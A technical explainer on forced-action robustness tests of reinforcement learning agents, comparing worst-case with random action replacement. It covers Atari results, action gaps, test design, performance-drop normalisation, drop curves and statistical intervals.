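# Forced-action tests of reinforcement learning policies: worst actions versus random actions

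## What does it mean to force an agent off its chosen action?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. In a forced-action test, the tester runs the agent after its training has ended and, on some fraction of its steps, replaces the action it chose with a different one. The tester then measures how much score the agent loses. The replacement may be a random draw from the available actions or the action the tester expects to do the most harm.

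*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) tested random forced actions on *Phoenix*, an Atari game in which the player's ship has to dodge many projectiles. The agent averaged about 330,000 points when it always took its chosen action, 194,000 with random actions on 1% of steps, and 94,000 with random actions on 3% of steps. The 3% rate therefore removed more than 70% of its points, although slightly fewer than 3% of its actions actually changed, because a random draw sometimes matches the agent's choice. Even then, the agent scored far above the human reference score of about 7,200 and the roughly 760 points earned by purely random play. A higher score without forcing doesn't guarantee a higher score with it. A variant of the agent without one component of its network averaged 406,000 without forcing and only 171,000 at the 1% rate, though the two agents' error ranges overlap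 in both conditions.

The forcing rate, $p$, is the fraction of steps that the tester forces. Early Atari researchers commonly let their agents act at random 5% of the time, as Hausknecht and Stone (2015) recount in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*. Atari games are deterministic, so the same sequence of button presses always produces the same game. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence, and one reason its score might fall under forcing is that random presses disrupt that sequence. Hausknecht and Stone found that a rate of 0.5% was enough to wreck the scores of an agent that had evolved to memorise.

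### Values, estimates and gaps

At each step the agent receives a state $s$, which in Atari is the last few frames of the screen, and picks an action $a$ from a fixed list of joystick moves. It then receives a reward and a new state. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, which is one play of the game. During training, later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their weight by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. Clark and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about a twentieth as much as an immediate one.

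The true action value is the return to expect from taking a given action now and following the policy ever after:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right].$$

This number depends on both the policy and the game. A tester with a simulator can approximate it by restarting from the same state many times, taking the action, and averaging the returns that follow. The agent can't do this, so it relies on an estimated action value, $Q(s,a)$, which its neural network computes from the screen and which may be wrong. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

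Suppose a projectile is coming down on the ship from the right, and the player has four moves. The numbers are invented.

| Action | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | 10 | 10.2 |
| Fire | 9 | 8.5 |
| Stay still | 4 | 3 |
| Move right | 2 | 6 |

The greedy choice is to move left, which is correct. The action gap is the difference in value between the chosen action and another action in the same state. Between moving left and firing, the true gap is 1 and the estimated gap is 1.7. Forcing the agent to fire at this one step lowers its expected return by 1 point, and forcing it to move right lowers it by 8. A uniformly random action lowers it by 3.75 on average, because the four possible losses are 0, 1, 6 and 8. The agent's own estimates rank staying still as the worst action, so a tester who relies on them will cause a loss of 6 and miss the larger loss from moving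 right. These losses assume that the agent is back in control from the next step onwards. A real test forces more steps later in the episode, so its total loss is not simply a sum of gaps from a table like this one.

Many papers reserve "action gap" for the difference between the two highest estimates. Clark and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.28 for their *Phoenix* agent, with training rewards clipped between −1 and 1. A gap that small is compatible with losing two fifths of the score at a forcing rate of 1%, because a random draw can also select lower-ranked actions, and the gap doesn't limit how bad those are.

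Most of the Atari agents in this literature are deep Q-networks or descendants of them. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, set out the method compactly. The network takes in a state and puts out one estimate per action. As the agent plays, it stores each step in a memory, the replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Training draws records from the buffer at random and computes a target for each one,

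$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-),$$

which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as judged by an older copy of the network with parameters $\theta^-$. The training step then shifts $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. (Strictly, the method aims at the values of the best possible policy. Those coincide with $Q^\pi$ only if training has made the agent's policy optimal.)

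Each record supplies a target only for the action the agent took. The estimates for the other actions in that state change only because all the estimates share most of the network's weights. So it matters how often the agent tries each action. Agents usually explore with an epsilon-greedy rule, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as taking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise, with $\epsilon$ often shrinking during training. With four actions and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the agent tries each non-greedy action on average once in 400 visits. A random-action test applies the same rule after training, with $p$ in place of $\epsilon$.

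Evidence suggests that estimates from such thin data are unreliable. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of networks on identical data in identical order, where only one network of each pair controlled the play that produced the data. The two networks gave similar values to the action that the controlling network normally took, but agreed less on the values of the other actions. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this disagreement to a shortage of data about inferior actions and to neural networks' tendency to extrapolate wrongly where data is short. The passive network did better when the controlling network explored more, which is consistent with this explanation.

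The passive network is an extreme case because it never acts on its mistaken preferences, so it can't learn from the results. An ordinary agent that overrates an action enough to choose it soon collects data that lowers the estimate. But this corrects only errors that change what the agent does. Although the table's estimate for moving right is 4 points too high, a greedy agent would still never move right, so its own play would not reveal the mistake.

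### Three places to interfere

Forcing an action is one of several ways to disturb an agent. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a software benchmark for agents under disturbance, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment.

A forced-action test changes only the action that is executed. The agent sees the true state before and after the forced step, and the rules of the game stay the same. Other tests alter what the agent observes, so that it chooses on false information but the environment still carries out its choice. Clark and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, randomly shifting the brightness, saturation and hue of every frame by 10%, and their *Phoenix* agent's score fell from 330,000 points to 212,000. A tester can also alter the environment, so that its dynamics or rewards differ from those in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning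 Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports tests of this kind, in which agents trained on 17 Atari games played modified versions of the same games.

Mathematically the line between changing the action and changing the dynamics is thinner than that makes it sound. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study an agent whose action gives way, with a fixed probability, to one chosen by an adversary. Write $\nu$ for the rule that picks the forced action and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. An agent under forcing then behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent in a game with the transition probabilities

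$$P_p(s' \mid s,a) = (1-p)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + p \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b),$$

and with rewards mixed in the same proportions. In this altered game every button has a probability $p$ of doing what some other button does. Tessler and colleagues show on this basis that forced actions are a special case of uncertain dynamics.

Forcing an agent off its chosen action is a mild intervention in one respect, because every forced action is a legal move and so leads only to states the original game could have produced. But forced steps tend to lead into off-policy states, which the agent could reach but does not reach by following its own policy. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used forced steps for this purpose in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let agents play a copy of the Atari game *Amidar*, made them take 10 or 20 random actions in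 a row, and then handed control back. In normal play, the agent's errors in estimating the value of its state were small and about equally likely to be too high or too low, but in off-policy states it consistently overestimated the value.

Replacing an action also differs from adding a disturbance to it. In robotics, an action is often a continuous quantity such as a force, so a disturbance can be added to it. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The agents tolerated disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. I would not assume that this ranking holds when actions are replaced.

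A push measured in newtons and a sensor error measured in radians can't be compared on a common scale. A forced step also differs from a push because it removes the agent's command instead of adding to it.

### What the forced actions stand for

Outside the laboratory, an agent's chosen action can be changed or delayed for many reasons. Gu and colleagues list inaccurate execution and system malfunctions. Glossop and colleagues add motors that do not deliver what the controller commands, and delays between command and movement. Tessler and colleagues liken a replaced action to a sudden push, and an action with something added to it to a constant opposing force. Witty and colleagues mention switching control between an agent and a human. An agent can also slip, as when a wheel spins on a wet floor.

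Random forcing is a fair model of when such events happen if their cause is unrelated to the agent's state. A loose contact or a dropped command, for example, can happen in safe and dangerous moments alike, and random forcing chooses its steps the same way. It is a poorer model of which action the agent ends up taking. A uniform draw gives every action the same chance, while a jammed motor keeps producing the same wrong action and a delay tends to repeat the previous one.

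Worst-case forcing most clearly resembles an attacker who has gained access to the command channel, or an opponent who shoves a robot just as it is off balance. Gu and colleagues point out that it also suits designers who put safety first and want to know how an agent performs in the worst case within set limits, whether or not there is an attacker. Some accidents also resemble worst-case forcing, such as when a motor that stalls under heavy load tends to fail when the robot most needs it.

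Neither worst actions nor random actions model an operator's override well. The operator has reasons, often good ones, so the forced action may be better than the agent's own. The operator may also have a goal other than a high score. Witty and colleagues note that human players sometimes care more about novelty or entertainment.

The two versions of the test therefore measure different things. Let $J(p,\nu)$ be the expected return when the rule $\nu$ picks the action on a fraction $p$ of steps. A random-action test measures $J(p,\nu)$ with $\nu$ uniform over the available actions, which shows how the agent copes with ordinary mistakes. A worst-action test is meant to measure $\min_\nu J(p,\nu)$, the expected return under the most harmful mistakes. An agent can do well on average even if a few actions in a few states would ruin its return, and random draws at a low rate will seldom find those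 actions.

Random actions are also easy to generate, while the worst action is hard to find in a game that runs for thousands of steps, so testers approximate it. Some train a second policy to do as much harm as possible. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, instead forces the action that the agent estimates to have the lowest value. This takes almost no computation, but errors in the agent's estimates can lead to the wrong choice, and Korkmaz reports that some training methods produce estimates that rank actions in the wrong order.

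## How is a forced-action test run and scored?

To run a forced-action test, the tester works through these steps:

1. Stop the agent's training and fix its policy, with any exploration noise switched off.
2. Run the agent for many episodes without interfering, and average the scores. These are the clean runs.
3. Choose a forcing rate $p$ and a rule that picks the steps to force.
4. Choose a rule that picks the forced action.
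5. Run the agent again. At every step it sees the true state and picks an action, but on forced steps the environment receives the forced action instead. Log both actions.
6. Average the scores of the forced runs, and convert the loss into a performance drop.
7. Repeat at other forcing rates, and with other agents trained in the same way from different random seeds.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) tested agents on the Atari games *Pong* and *Beamrider*. The software behind some of these agents adds noise to their value estimates even after training, so the same frame can produce slightly different estimates. Even the clean runs that begin the test may therefore contain choices that such an agent would not have made without the noise.

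The test is also run after training has stopped, which affects what it measures. Gu and colleagues distinguish post-training tests, in which the disturbance appears only at test time, from in-training tests, in which the agent also learns under it. When they added random noise to the observations and actions of a simulated running robot, its performance fell faster if it had not trained with the noise. An in-training test therefore partly measures how well the agent has adapted to the disturbance.

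A smaller decision is whether to tell the agent that its action was replaced. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), a study of adversaries that interfere with a player's moves, the player gets no notice. Notice hardly matters for an agent that sees only the last few frames of a game, but some agents take their own past actions as input. If the tester feeds such an agent the action it chose instead of the one the environment executed, its record of the game becomes false, so the test alters its observations as well as its actions.

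### Choosing the steps

The simplest way to choose which steps to force is to force each one independently with probability $p$. In an episode of 1,000 steps at a rate of 1%, this forces 10 steps on average, and usually between 4 and 16. Korkmaz instead forces a preselected fraction of the states in an episode, sampled uniformly at random. This removes the variation in the count, but the tester has to know how long the episode will last, and forcing may shorten it. The tester can use the length of a clean run as an estimate.

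Actions can also be forced on a fixed schedule. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) tested agents that drove a simulated racing car, and forced one action after every ten of the agent's own, a forcing rate of one step in eleven, or 9.1%. Gu and colleagues' software can disturb an agent at fixed intervals or in a random pattern, and in some of their tests they add noise every 50 or 100 steps.

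A schedule like Pan and colleagues' never forces two steps in a row, whereas choosing each step at random at the same average rate would do so about eight times in 1,000 steps. An agent that can recover from one bad action but not from two in succession will therefore look more robust under the schedule. A regular schedule can also line up with the cycle of a repetitive game, so that the forced steps keep landing on safe moments or on dangerous ones.

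Grushin and colleagues force bursts. They let the agent play to some step $t$, make it take $n$ random actions in a row, and then return control to it. They define the criticality of that moment as the expected loss,

$$c(t,n;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R],$$

where $R$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with its actions randomised for $n$ steps. They used bursts of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. A burst has no natural forcing rate, because its effect depends on its length and on when it starts. It suits a tester who wants to know how dangerous a particular moment is, whereas a coin toss suits one who wants an average over the whole episode. A tester can also aim at particular steps deliberately, which matters a great deal in games where a few steps decide the score.

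In many games a mistake can end the episode, so the tester can't control how many steps are forced. Suppose clean runs last 1,000 steps and the tester forces 5% of steps, or about 50 in a full run. An agent that dies at step 300 will have had only about 15 forced steps, while one that survives to the end will have had about 50. Dividing each agent's loss by its number of forced steps doesn't make the comparison fair, because the first agent's forced steps all came early in the game. Choosing the steps in advance doesn't help either, since that agent never reaches the later ones.

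Some testers choose when a burst starts so that every forced step takes place. Witty and colleagues chose starting points where the episode would not end before the burst did. Grushin and colleagues never start a burst in the last 32 steps of a clean episode. These rules make the measurements cleaner, but they leave out moments when the agent is close to losing. That suited Witty and colleagues, who used bursts to put agents into off-policy states and see what they did next. In a test of how much damage forced actions do, leaving out those moments probably understates the damage. A tester should therefore report the average episode length and the number of forced steps alongside $p$.

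### Choosing the action

In the earlier example of a ship with a projectile falling towards it, moving left, firing, staying still and moving right have true values of 10, 9, 4 and 2. The agent estimates these values at 10.2, 8.5, 3 and 6, and moves left. The table gives the loss under each rule when only this step is forced and the agent controls the ship afterwards.

| Rule for the forced action | What the tester needs | Forced action | Loss in true value |
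|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all actions | A list of actions | Any of the four | 3.75 on average |
| Uniform over the others | The list and the agent's choice | Any of the other three | 5 on average |
| Second-highest estimate | The agent's estimates | Fire | 1 |
| Third-highest estimate | The agent's estimates | Move right | 8 |
| Lowest estimate | The agent's estimates | Stay still | 6 |
| Lowest value in simulated rollouts | A simulator that can restart from a saved state | Move right, given enough rollouts | 8 |
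| Trained adversary | Time to train it | Depends on its training | At most 8 |

**Random draws.** With $K$ actions, a uniform draw picks the agent's own choice $1/K$ of the time. The rate at which the agent really deviates from its policy is therefore

$$p\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

A random action sometimes matches the agent's own choice, so a random test changes fewer actions than it forces. At a forcing rate of 1%, it changes 0.75% of the agent's actions when there are four to choose from and 0.94% when there are eighteen. Pan and colleagues' car has nine, so their forcing rate of 9.1% changes about 8.1% of the agent's actions.

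Duplicate actions lower the rate further. If $d$ of the $K$ actions, including the agent's own choice, have the same effect in the current state, the rate is $p(1-d/K)$. With $K=18$ and $d=6$, a forcing rate of 1% changes what happens on only 0.67% of steps. Actions can be duplicates because some buttons have no effect in a game, or have none for a while, as when a ship can't fire until its last shot has landed. The same $p$ may therefore disturb two games by quite different amounts.

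Drawing only from the other actions raises the deviation rate to $p$, if there are no duplicates. Under coin-toss forcing, drawing from all the actions at rate $p$ is equivalent to drawing from only the others at rate $p(1-1/K)$, so readers can convert between the two if the tester says which was used.

**Ranked actions.** Korkmaz sorts the actions in each state by the agent's estimates, so that $a_1$ is the agent's choice, $a_2$ is its second-best action and so on, and then forces $a_i$ for some fixed $i$. In the most basic version, the tester forces $a_i$ in one randomly chosen state and lets the agent play on undisturbed. This matches the definition of an action value. If the estimates put the actions in the right order, the performance drops should satisfy

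$$0 = P_1 \le P_2 \le \dots \le P_K.$$

The losses in the table don't follow this order, because forcing the third-ranked action lowers the return by 8, while forcing the fourth-ranked action lowers it by 6. Ranked forcing therefore tests the agent's estimates as well as its policy.

For the same reason, the action a policy ranks last may not be the worst one. Grushin and colleagues considered forcing the lowest-ranked action but decided against it, because that action may not be bad at all, and the tester would then miss a dangerous moment. Gu and colleagues recommend random disturbances as the easy setting of a test and adversarial ones as the hard setting. That order holds when the adversary is competent, but an agent's own estimates may not identify the most harmful action. If the agent in the example had ranked firing last, forcing its lowest-ranked action would have lost 1 point, compared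 with 3.75 for a random action.

**Simulated rollouts.** A tester with a simulator can instead run rollouts, which are repeated plays from the same saved state, and force the action with the lowest average return. Grushin and colleagues used rollouts to measure the loss from random bursts, and their settings show roughly how much computation this takes. They stopped each rollout after $h$ steps, where $h$ is the smallest whole number for which $\gamma^h$ is at most 1%, or 459 steps with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. They ran at least 10 rollouts for each measurement and continued until the 95% margin of error was at most 0.2 units of reward.

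At these settings, comparing four actions would take at least 18,360 simulated steps for every forced step in the test. Grushin and colleagues took about a week to collect data for two agents on each of two games, using a desktop with one graphics card. Searching for the worst sequence of actions takes far more computation, because there are $K^n$ sequences of length $n$, or more than four billion with four actions and 16 steps. Rollouts of single actions assume that the agent chooses every later action, so picking the worst action at each forced step may not produce the worst sequence.

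**Trained adversaries.** Pan and colleagues trained a second driver as an adversary. It had the same nine actions as the agent, and its reward was the negative of the agent's. Its value updates counted the rewards from the agent's next ten steps and then the value of the adversary's own next turn, so it could learn to set up a crash over several turns. A search for the worst single action can't do this.

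During training, the adversary was rewarded both for lowering the expected return and for taking actions whose value was uncertain. Its network had ten outputs for each action, each a separate estimate of the action's value, and an action earned a bonus of 0.1 times the variance of these estimates. Pan and colleagues added this bonus to draw the adversary towards risky situations, where they expected to find catastrophes. At test time the adversary used only the average of the estimates.

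The damage a trained adversary does is a lower bound on the damage possible. A better-trained one might do more, so a small loss could mean either that the agent is robust or that the adversary is weak. Comparisons therefore need equally trained adversaries. *When Actions Disappear* trains two adversaries with the same algorithm for the same number of iterations. One replaces the player's chosen action with another legal one or with no action, and the other removes actions from the player's options before the player chooses. When two agents are compared, each needs an adversary trained against it for the same amount of time, because an adversary trained against only one agent may have learned little about the other's weaknesses.

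When actions are continuous, there is no list to draw from, so recent work usually adds a disturbance to the action instead. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an adversary adds a disturbance $\delta_t$ at every step, and no component of $\delta_t$ may exceed a limit $\epsilon$. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), which tests a way of detecting trouble in deployed agents, includes random noise of 1%, 3% and 4% on the actions. In both cases the tester varies the size of the disturbance, not how often it occurs. One can plot score against disturbance size, as with forcing rate, but a size of 3% is not comparable to a forcing rate of 3%.

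### From scores to a performance drop

The tester first chooses which score to use for calculating the loss. Atari testers commonly use the points shown on the screen. Grushin and colleagues use the discounted return, because that is what the agent learned to maximise. With their discount factor, points lost 459 steps after a forced action count only 1% as much as points lost immediately, so a mistake whose consequences come late will look almost harmless.

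A single total can also hide what went wrong, since a car that crashed once might score the same as one that drove cautiously throughout. Pan and colleagues report the car's progress separately from a penalty for catastrophes such as collisions.

The spread of outcomes can be a misleading measure of danger, as Grushin and colleagues show with an invented example. In the first version, the policy picks the one action out of 21 that earns 100, and each of the others earns −100. Any other action therefore earns 200 less than the policy's choice. In the second version, the 21 rewards are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, and the policy again picks the best. A random action now earns only 100 less on average, yet the variance of the rewards is about twice as high.

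Scores from different games have different scales, so testers divide the loss by a reference distance. The performance drop is

$$D = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{forced}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{min}}},$$

where $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{forced}}$ are the average scores with and without the agent in full control, and $S_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest score available in the game. This is the formula that Korkmaz, in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, used in 2021 and again in the 2026 paper. A drop of 0 means that forcing cost nothing, and a drop of 1 means that the agent fell to the minimum. Korkmaz describes the scale as running from 0 to 1, but a measured drop can be slightly negative. This happens when the forced runs get lucky, or when the forced actions are better than the agent's own.

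Dividing by the clean score alone, though simpler, fails when that score is close to zero. In *When Actions Disappear*, a player of Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, earned −0.02 on average without interference and −0.24 when a trained adversary replaced its actions. That is a loss of 1,100% of the clean score. Using −2, the most a player can lose in a hand, as the minimum score gives a performance drop of 0.11.

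### Which score should count as the bottom?

Some testers measure the drop against the score of an agent that acts entirely at random, instead of the minimum score. This can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent scores 1,000 in clean runs and 700 in forced runs, the minimum is 0, and a random agent scores 400. The 300-point loss is 0.30 of the 1,000-point gap between the clean score and the minimum, but 0.50 of the 600-point gap between the clean score and the random agent's score.

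The choice can even reverse the order of two agents in the same game:

| | Clean score | Forced score | Drop, minimum of 0 | Drop, random score of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,000 | 700 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 600 | 450 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Agent B looks sturdier than agent A on one scale and much more fragile on the other, and A scores more points with or without forcing. Both scales are valid, but a reader who sees only the drops can't tell that the scales disagree or that A scores more. When a random agent scores almost nothing, the two scales give nearly the same drop. Clark and colleagues' *Phoenix* agent, for example, has a drop of 0.41 on both scales at a forcing rate of 1%.

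The argument for using the random agent's score as the reference point is that it excludes points anyone could earn by pressing buttons blindly. It is also familiar from an influential 2015 paper on Atari agents, which set random play at 0 and a human player's score at 1. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recounts this convention but argues that a random agent's score means different things in different environments. In *Minecraft*, a game in which players build things out of blocks, an agent pressing random keys would hardly affect the world, so its score would be only slightly worse than if there were no agent at all. In an environment where random actions tend to wreck things, a random agent's score would represent something close to a disaster.

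A drop of 1 would then mean "about as bad as doing nothing" in one environment and "about as bad as destroying everything" in the other, so an average of the two would be hard to interpret. Marklund and colleagues wanted to define catastrophe for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, not to score forced-action tests. But one of the references they propose instead, the value attained when no agent is deployed, would also work in tests where a robot or player can safely stand idle.

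The choice of minimum score can also distort the results. Marklund and colleagues distinguish the worst return that any policy could achieve from the worst return that the scoring allows, which may be out of reach. Using a minimum that no policy can reach makes every drop look smaller. If the scoring in the example allowed −1,000 but the game were otherwise unchanged, agent A's drop would shrink from 0.30 to 0.15.

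Marklund and colleagues also object that the worst achievable return represents a malicious agent, whereas their concern is with misguided ones. That objection has little force here, because worst-action tests are often meant to imitate malicious interference.

Each kind of test has a reference score that makes its results run from 0 to 1. For a random-action test, the reference is the random agent's score, because a forcing rate of 100% turns any agent into a random agent and so gives a drop of exactly 1. For a worst-action test, the reference is the worst return that any policy could achieve, which a perfect test produces at a forcing rate of 100%. Comparing the two tests requires one reference for both, because with separate references a drop of 0.5 would stand for a different number of points in each. With a minimum score of 0 as the shared reference, agent A's drop under constant random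 forcing is 0.60.

### Drop curves and the area under them

A drop curve plots the performance drop against the forcing rate. Korkmaz defines the curve $P_i(\Omega)$ as the expected drop of an agent that takes its $i$-th best action in a random fraction $\Omega$ of states and its best action in the rest. The same definition works for any other rule that picks the forced action. Korkmaz summarizes a curve by the area under it from 0 to 1. A straight line from no loss at a rate of 0 to total loss at a rate of 1 has an area of 0.5, and Korkmaz's reported areas lie between 0.19 and 0.45.

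To compare two curves $F$ and $G$, Korkmaz says that $F$ $\tau$-dominates $G$ if

$$\int_0^1 \big(F(\Omega) - G(\Omega)\big)\, d\Omega > \tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$ above zero. The word "dominates" suggests that $F$ lies above $G$ everywhere, but the definition doesn't require this. The integral of a difference is the difference of the integrals, so the condition only says that one area exceeds the other by more than $\tau$. The curves may cross.

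The curves may cross at low forcing rates, which matter most. An agent in ordinary use might lose control of one step in a hundred, or one in twenty. But rates from 0 to 5% can contribute at most 0.05 to the area, even if the agent loses everything as soon as forcing begins. Half of the range is above 50%, where the tester chooses most of the actions. In a random-action test, every agent in the same game gets the same score at 100% forcing, so that end of the curve doesn't show how an agent copes with mistakes.

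Suppose a tester forces the lowest-ranked action on two agents. Agent C's drop rises in a straight line to 0.50 at a forcing rate of 5%, then rises slowly to 0.70 at 100%. Agent D's drop is only 0.10 at 5%, but it reaches 1 at 30% and stays there. The areas under the curves are 0.58 for C and 0.84 for D, so D's curve $\tau$-dominates C's for any $\tau$ up to 0.25. D is the more fragile agent by this measure, but it would be a much better choice than C if only occasional slips were expected.

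The slope of the curve near $p=0$ is a better guide to occasional slips. When forced steps are rare, they seldom affect one another, and the total loss is close to a sum of separate losses. For coin-toss forcing and undiscounted scores,

$$S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{forced}} \approx p \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[Q^\pi(s_t,\pi(s_t)) - \sum_b \nu(b \mid s_t)\, Q^\pi(s_t,b)\Big],$$

where $\nu$ is the rule that picks the forced action and the states $s_t$ come from clean runs. The bracket is the average loss from forcing one step and then leaving the agent alone. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and this loss averages 2 points, a forcing rate of 1% should cost about 20 points. The slope therefore depends on how well the agent copes with isolated mistakes, while the area depends mostly on what happens when it is hardly in control.

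The area can still be useful for Korkmaz's purpose, which is to check how agents rank their actions. The test uses the agent's estimates to pick the forced action at every rate, so even the right-hand end of a ranked curve partly reflects what the agent has learned. But a large area is weak evidence that an agent is fragile in normal use.

Measuring the slope requires closely spaced forcing rates near zero. With a minimum of 0, the *Phoenix* agent's drop was 0.41 at a forcing rate of 1% and 0.72 at 3%. A straight line from zero to the 3% point would have given a drop of only 0.24 at 1%. Grushin and colleagues point out a similar risk with bursts. They tested only certain burst lengths, so they could have missed an untested length that was more harmful than the tested lengths on either side of it.

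### Seeds, episodes and intervals

Chance affects the results in at least three ways. Two agents trained by the same method from different random seeds may learn different policies, episodes may vary, and the forced steps may fall at better or worse moments. Running more episodes reduces the last two sources of error but not the first.

Suppose the performance drop varies between agents with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between episodes of the same agent with a standard deviation of 0.20. A tester who runs one agent for 1,000 episodes estimates the training method's average drop with a standard error of 0.10. Running ten agents for ten episodes each reduces the standard error to 0.04 with a tenth as many episodes, but requires training ten agents.

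Korkmaz's 2021 paper reports averages over 10 episodes with standard errors, but not the number of training runs. Error bars like these show how precisely a test measured particular agents. They don't show whether another agent trained by the same method would behave the same way, so they can't support a claim about the method on their own.

The number of agents needed depends on whether the tester pools results from several games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends bootstrap intervals for pooled results. The tester resamples the existing runs with replacement, separately for each game, and recalculates the pooled score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. The paper tested this method by drawing small samples from 200 runs of one agent and counting how often the intervals contained the pooled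 score from all 200. The intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

A single environment needs more runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a deep Q-network learns a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. With 10 runs, four of the methods for calculating a confidence interval produced intervals that missed the true average. It took about 20 runs to get accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 to estimate the average accurately.

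Robustness studies vary in how well they meet this standard. Gu and colleagues test every method on the same seeds, three in single-agent experiments and five in multi-agent ones, and say they intend to add more. Sharing seeds makes the comparison fairer, but three runs are still too few for a reliable interval. *When Actions Disappear* uses 10 seeds and reports 95% intervals with both raw and normalised scores. In its poker test, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.05 without interference and from −0.33 to −0.15 with replaced actions. The two intervals don't overlap, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

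The interquartile mean gives steadier results from few runs by discarding the best and worst quarters of the runs and averaging the rest. It is risky for a worst-action test because the discarded runs may be the collapses the tester was looking for. Gu and colleagues mention the conditional value at risk, which instead averages only the worst outcomes, such as the lowest tenth. This measure needs many more runs because it ignores most of them.

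Matching the clean and forced runs also reduces noise. The tester starts both from the same state, uses the same random numbers to drive the environment, and averages the differences between paired runs. The benefit fades once a forced step makes the two runs diverge. At a forcing rate of 1%, the first forced step comes after about 100 steps on average, so matching helps most at the low rates where the slope is measured. *The Informational Cost of Agency* matches by agent instead, using each agent as its own baseline. Each of its 21 agents plays 14 undisturbed episodes before the disturbance begins, and each faces all eight types of disturbance, for a total of 168 trials.

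In a deterministic game, an agent that doesn't choose actions randomly will repeat the same clean run every time it starts from the same state. Grushin and colleagues therefore ran each clean continuation once and used the rest of their computing time for the forced ones. Ten identical clean runs would have a standard error of zero, but they would provide no information about how the agent performs from other starting states.

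Averaging the drops of several agents can give a different result from calculating one drop from their average scores. Suppose the minimum is 0, one agent falls from 1,000 points to 700, and another falls from 200 to 50. Their drops are 0.30 and 0.75, which average 0.53. Their average scores fall from 600 to 375, a drop of 0.38, because the stronger agent counts for more. Either figure is defensible if the tester says which it is. To calculate the confidence interval, the tester should resample whole agents and keep each one's clean and forced scores together, because the clean score appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction.

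## How much more damage should worst actions do than random ones?

Worst actions should cause between $K/(K-1)$ and $K$ times as much loss as random ones, where $K$ is the number of available actions, provided that forced steps are rare and the agent's own choices are the best available. The ratio should lie between 1.33 and 4 with four actions, and between 1.06 and 18 with the eighteen actions of the full Atari joystick. Both limits follow from an exact formula for the loss, which also explains why results can fall outside them when forced steps are common.

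### An exact formula for the loss

The earlier approximation for low forcing rates sums the average losses from single forced steps over the states of a clean run. Summing over the states of the forced run instead makes it exact.

To see why, let $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if nobody interferes. Follow a forced run, and at each step record how much the agent's prospects changed:

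$$r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

If we multiply the change at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps, every $V^\pi$ term except the first cancels against one from the neighbouring step. The total is therefore the return of the forced run minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, the expected return of a clean run.

After the agent's own action, the average change is zero, because $V^\pi$ already assumes that action. After a forced action $b$, the average change is a loss equal to the action gap, $\Delta(s,b) = V^\pi(s) - Q^\pi(s,b)$. If the tester forces each step with probability $p$ and the rule $\nu$ picks the forced action, then

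$$J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{forced}} = p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{forced}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_b \nu(b \mid s_t)\,\Delta(s_t,b)\right],$$

where each $J$ is an expected return. This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, a standard result that compares any two policies in the same way.

The formula is correct even when more forced steps follow, because each adds its own gap to the sum. The agent's estimated action values aren't in the formula. They affect the loss only by determining which actions the agent chooses, or which ones the tester forces if the tester uses those values to pick.

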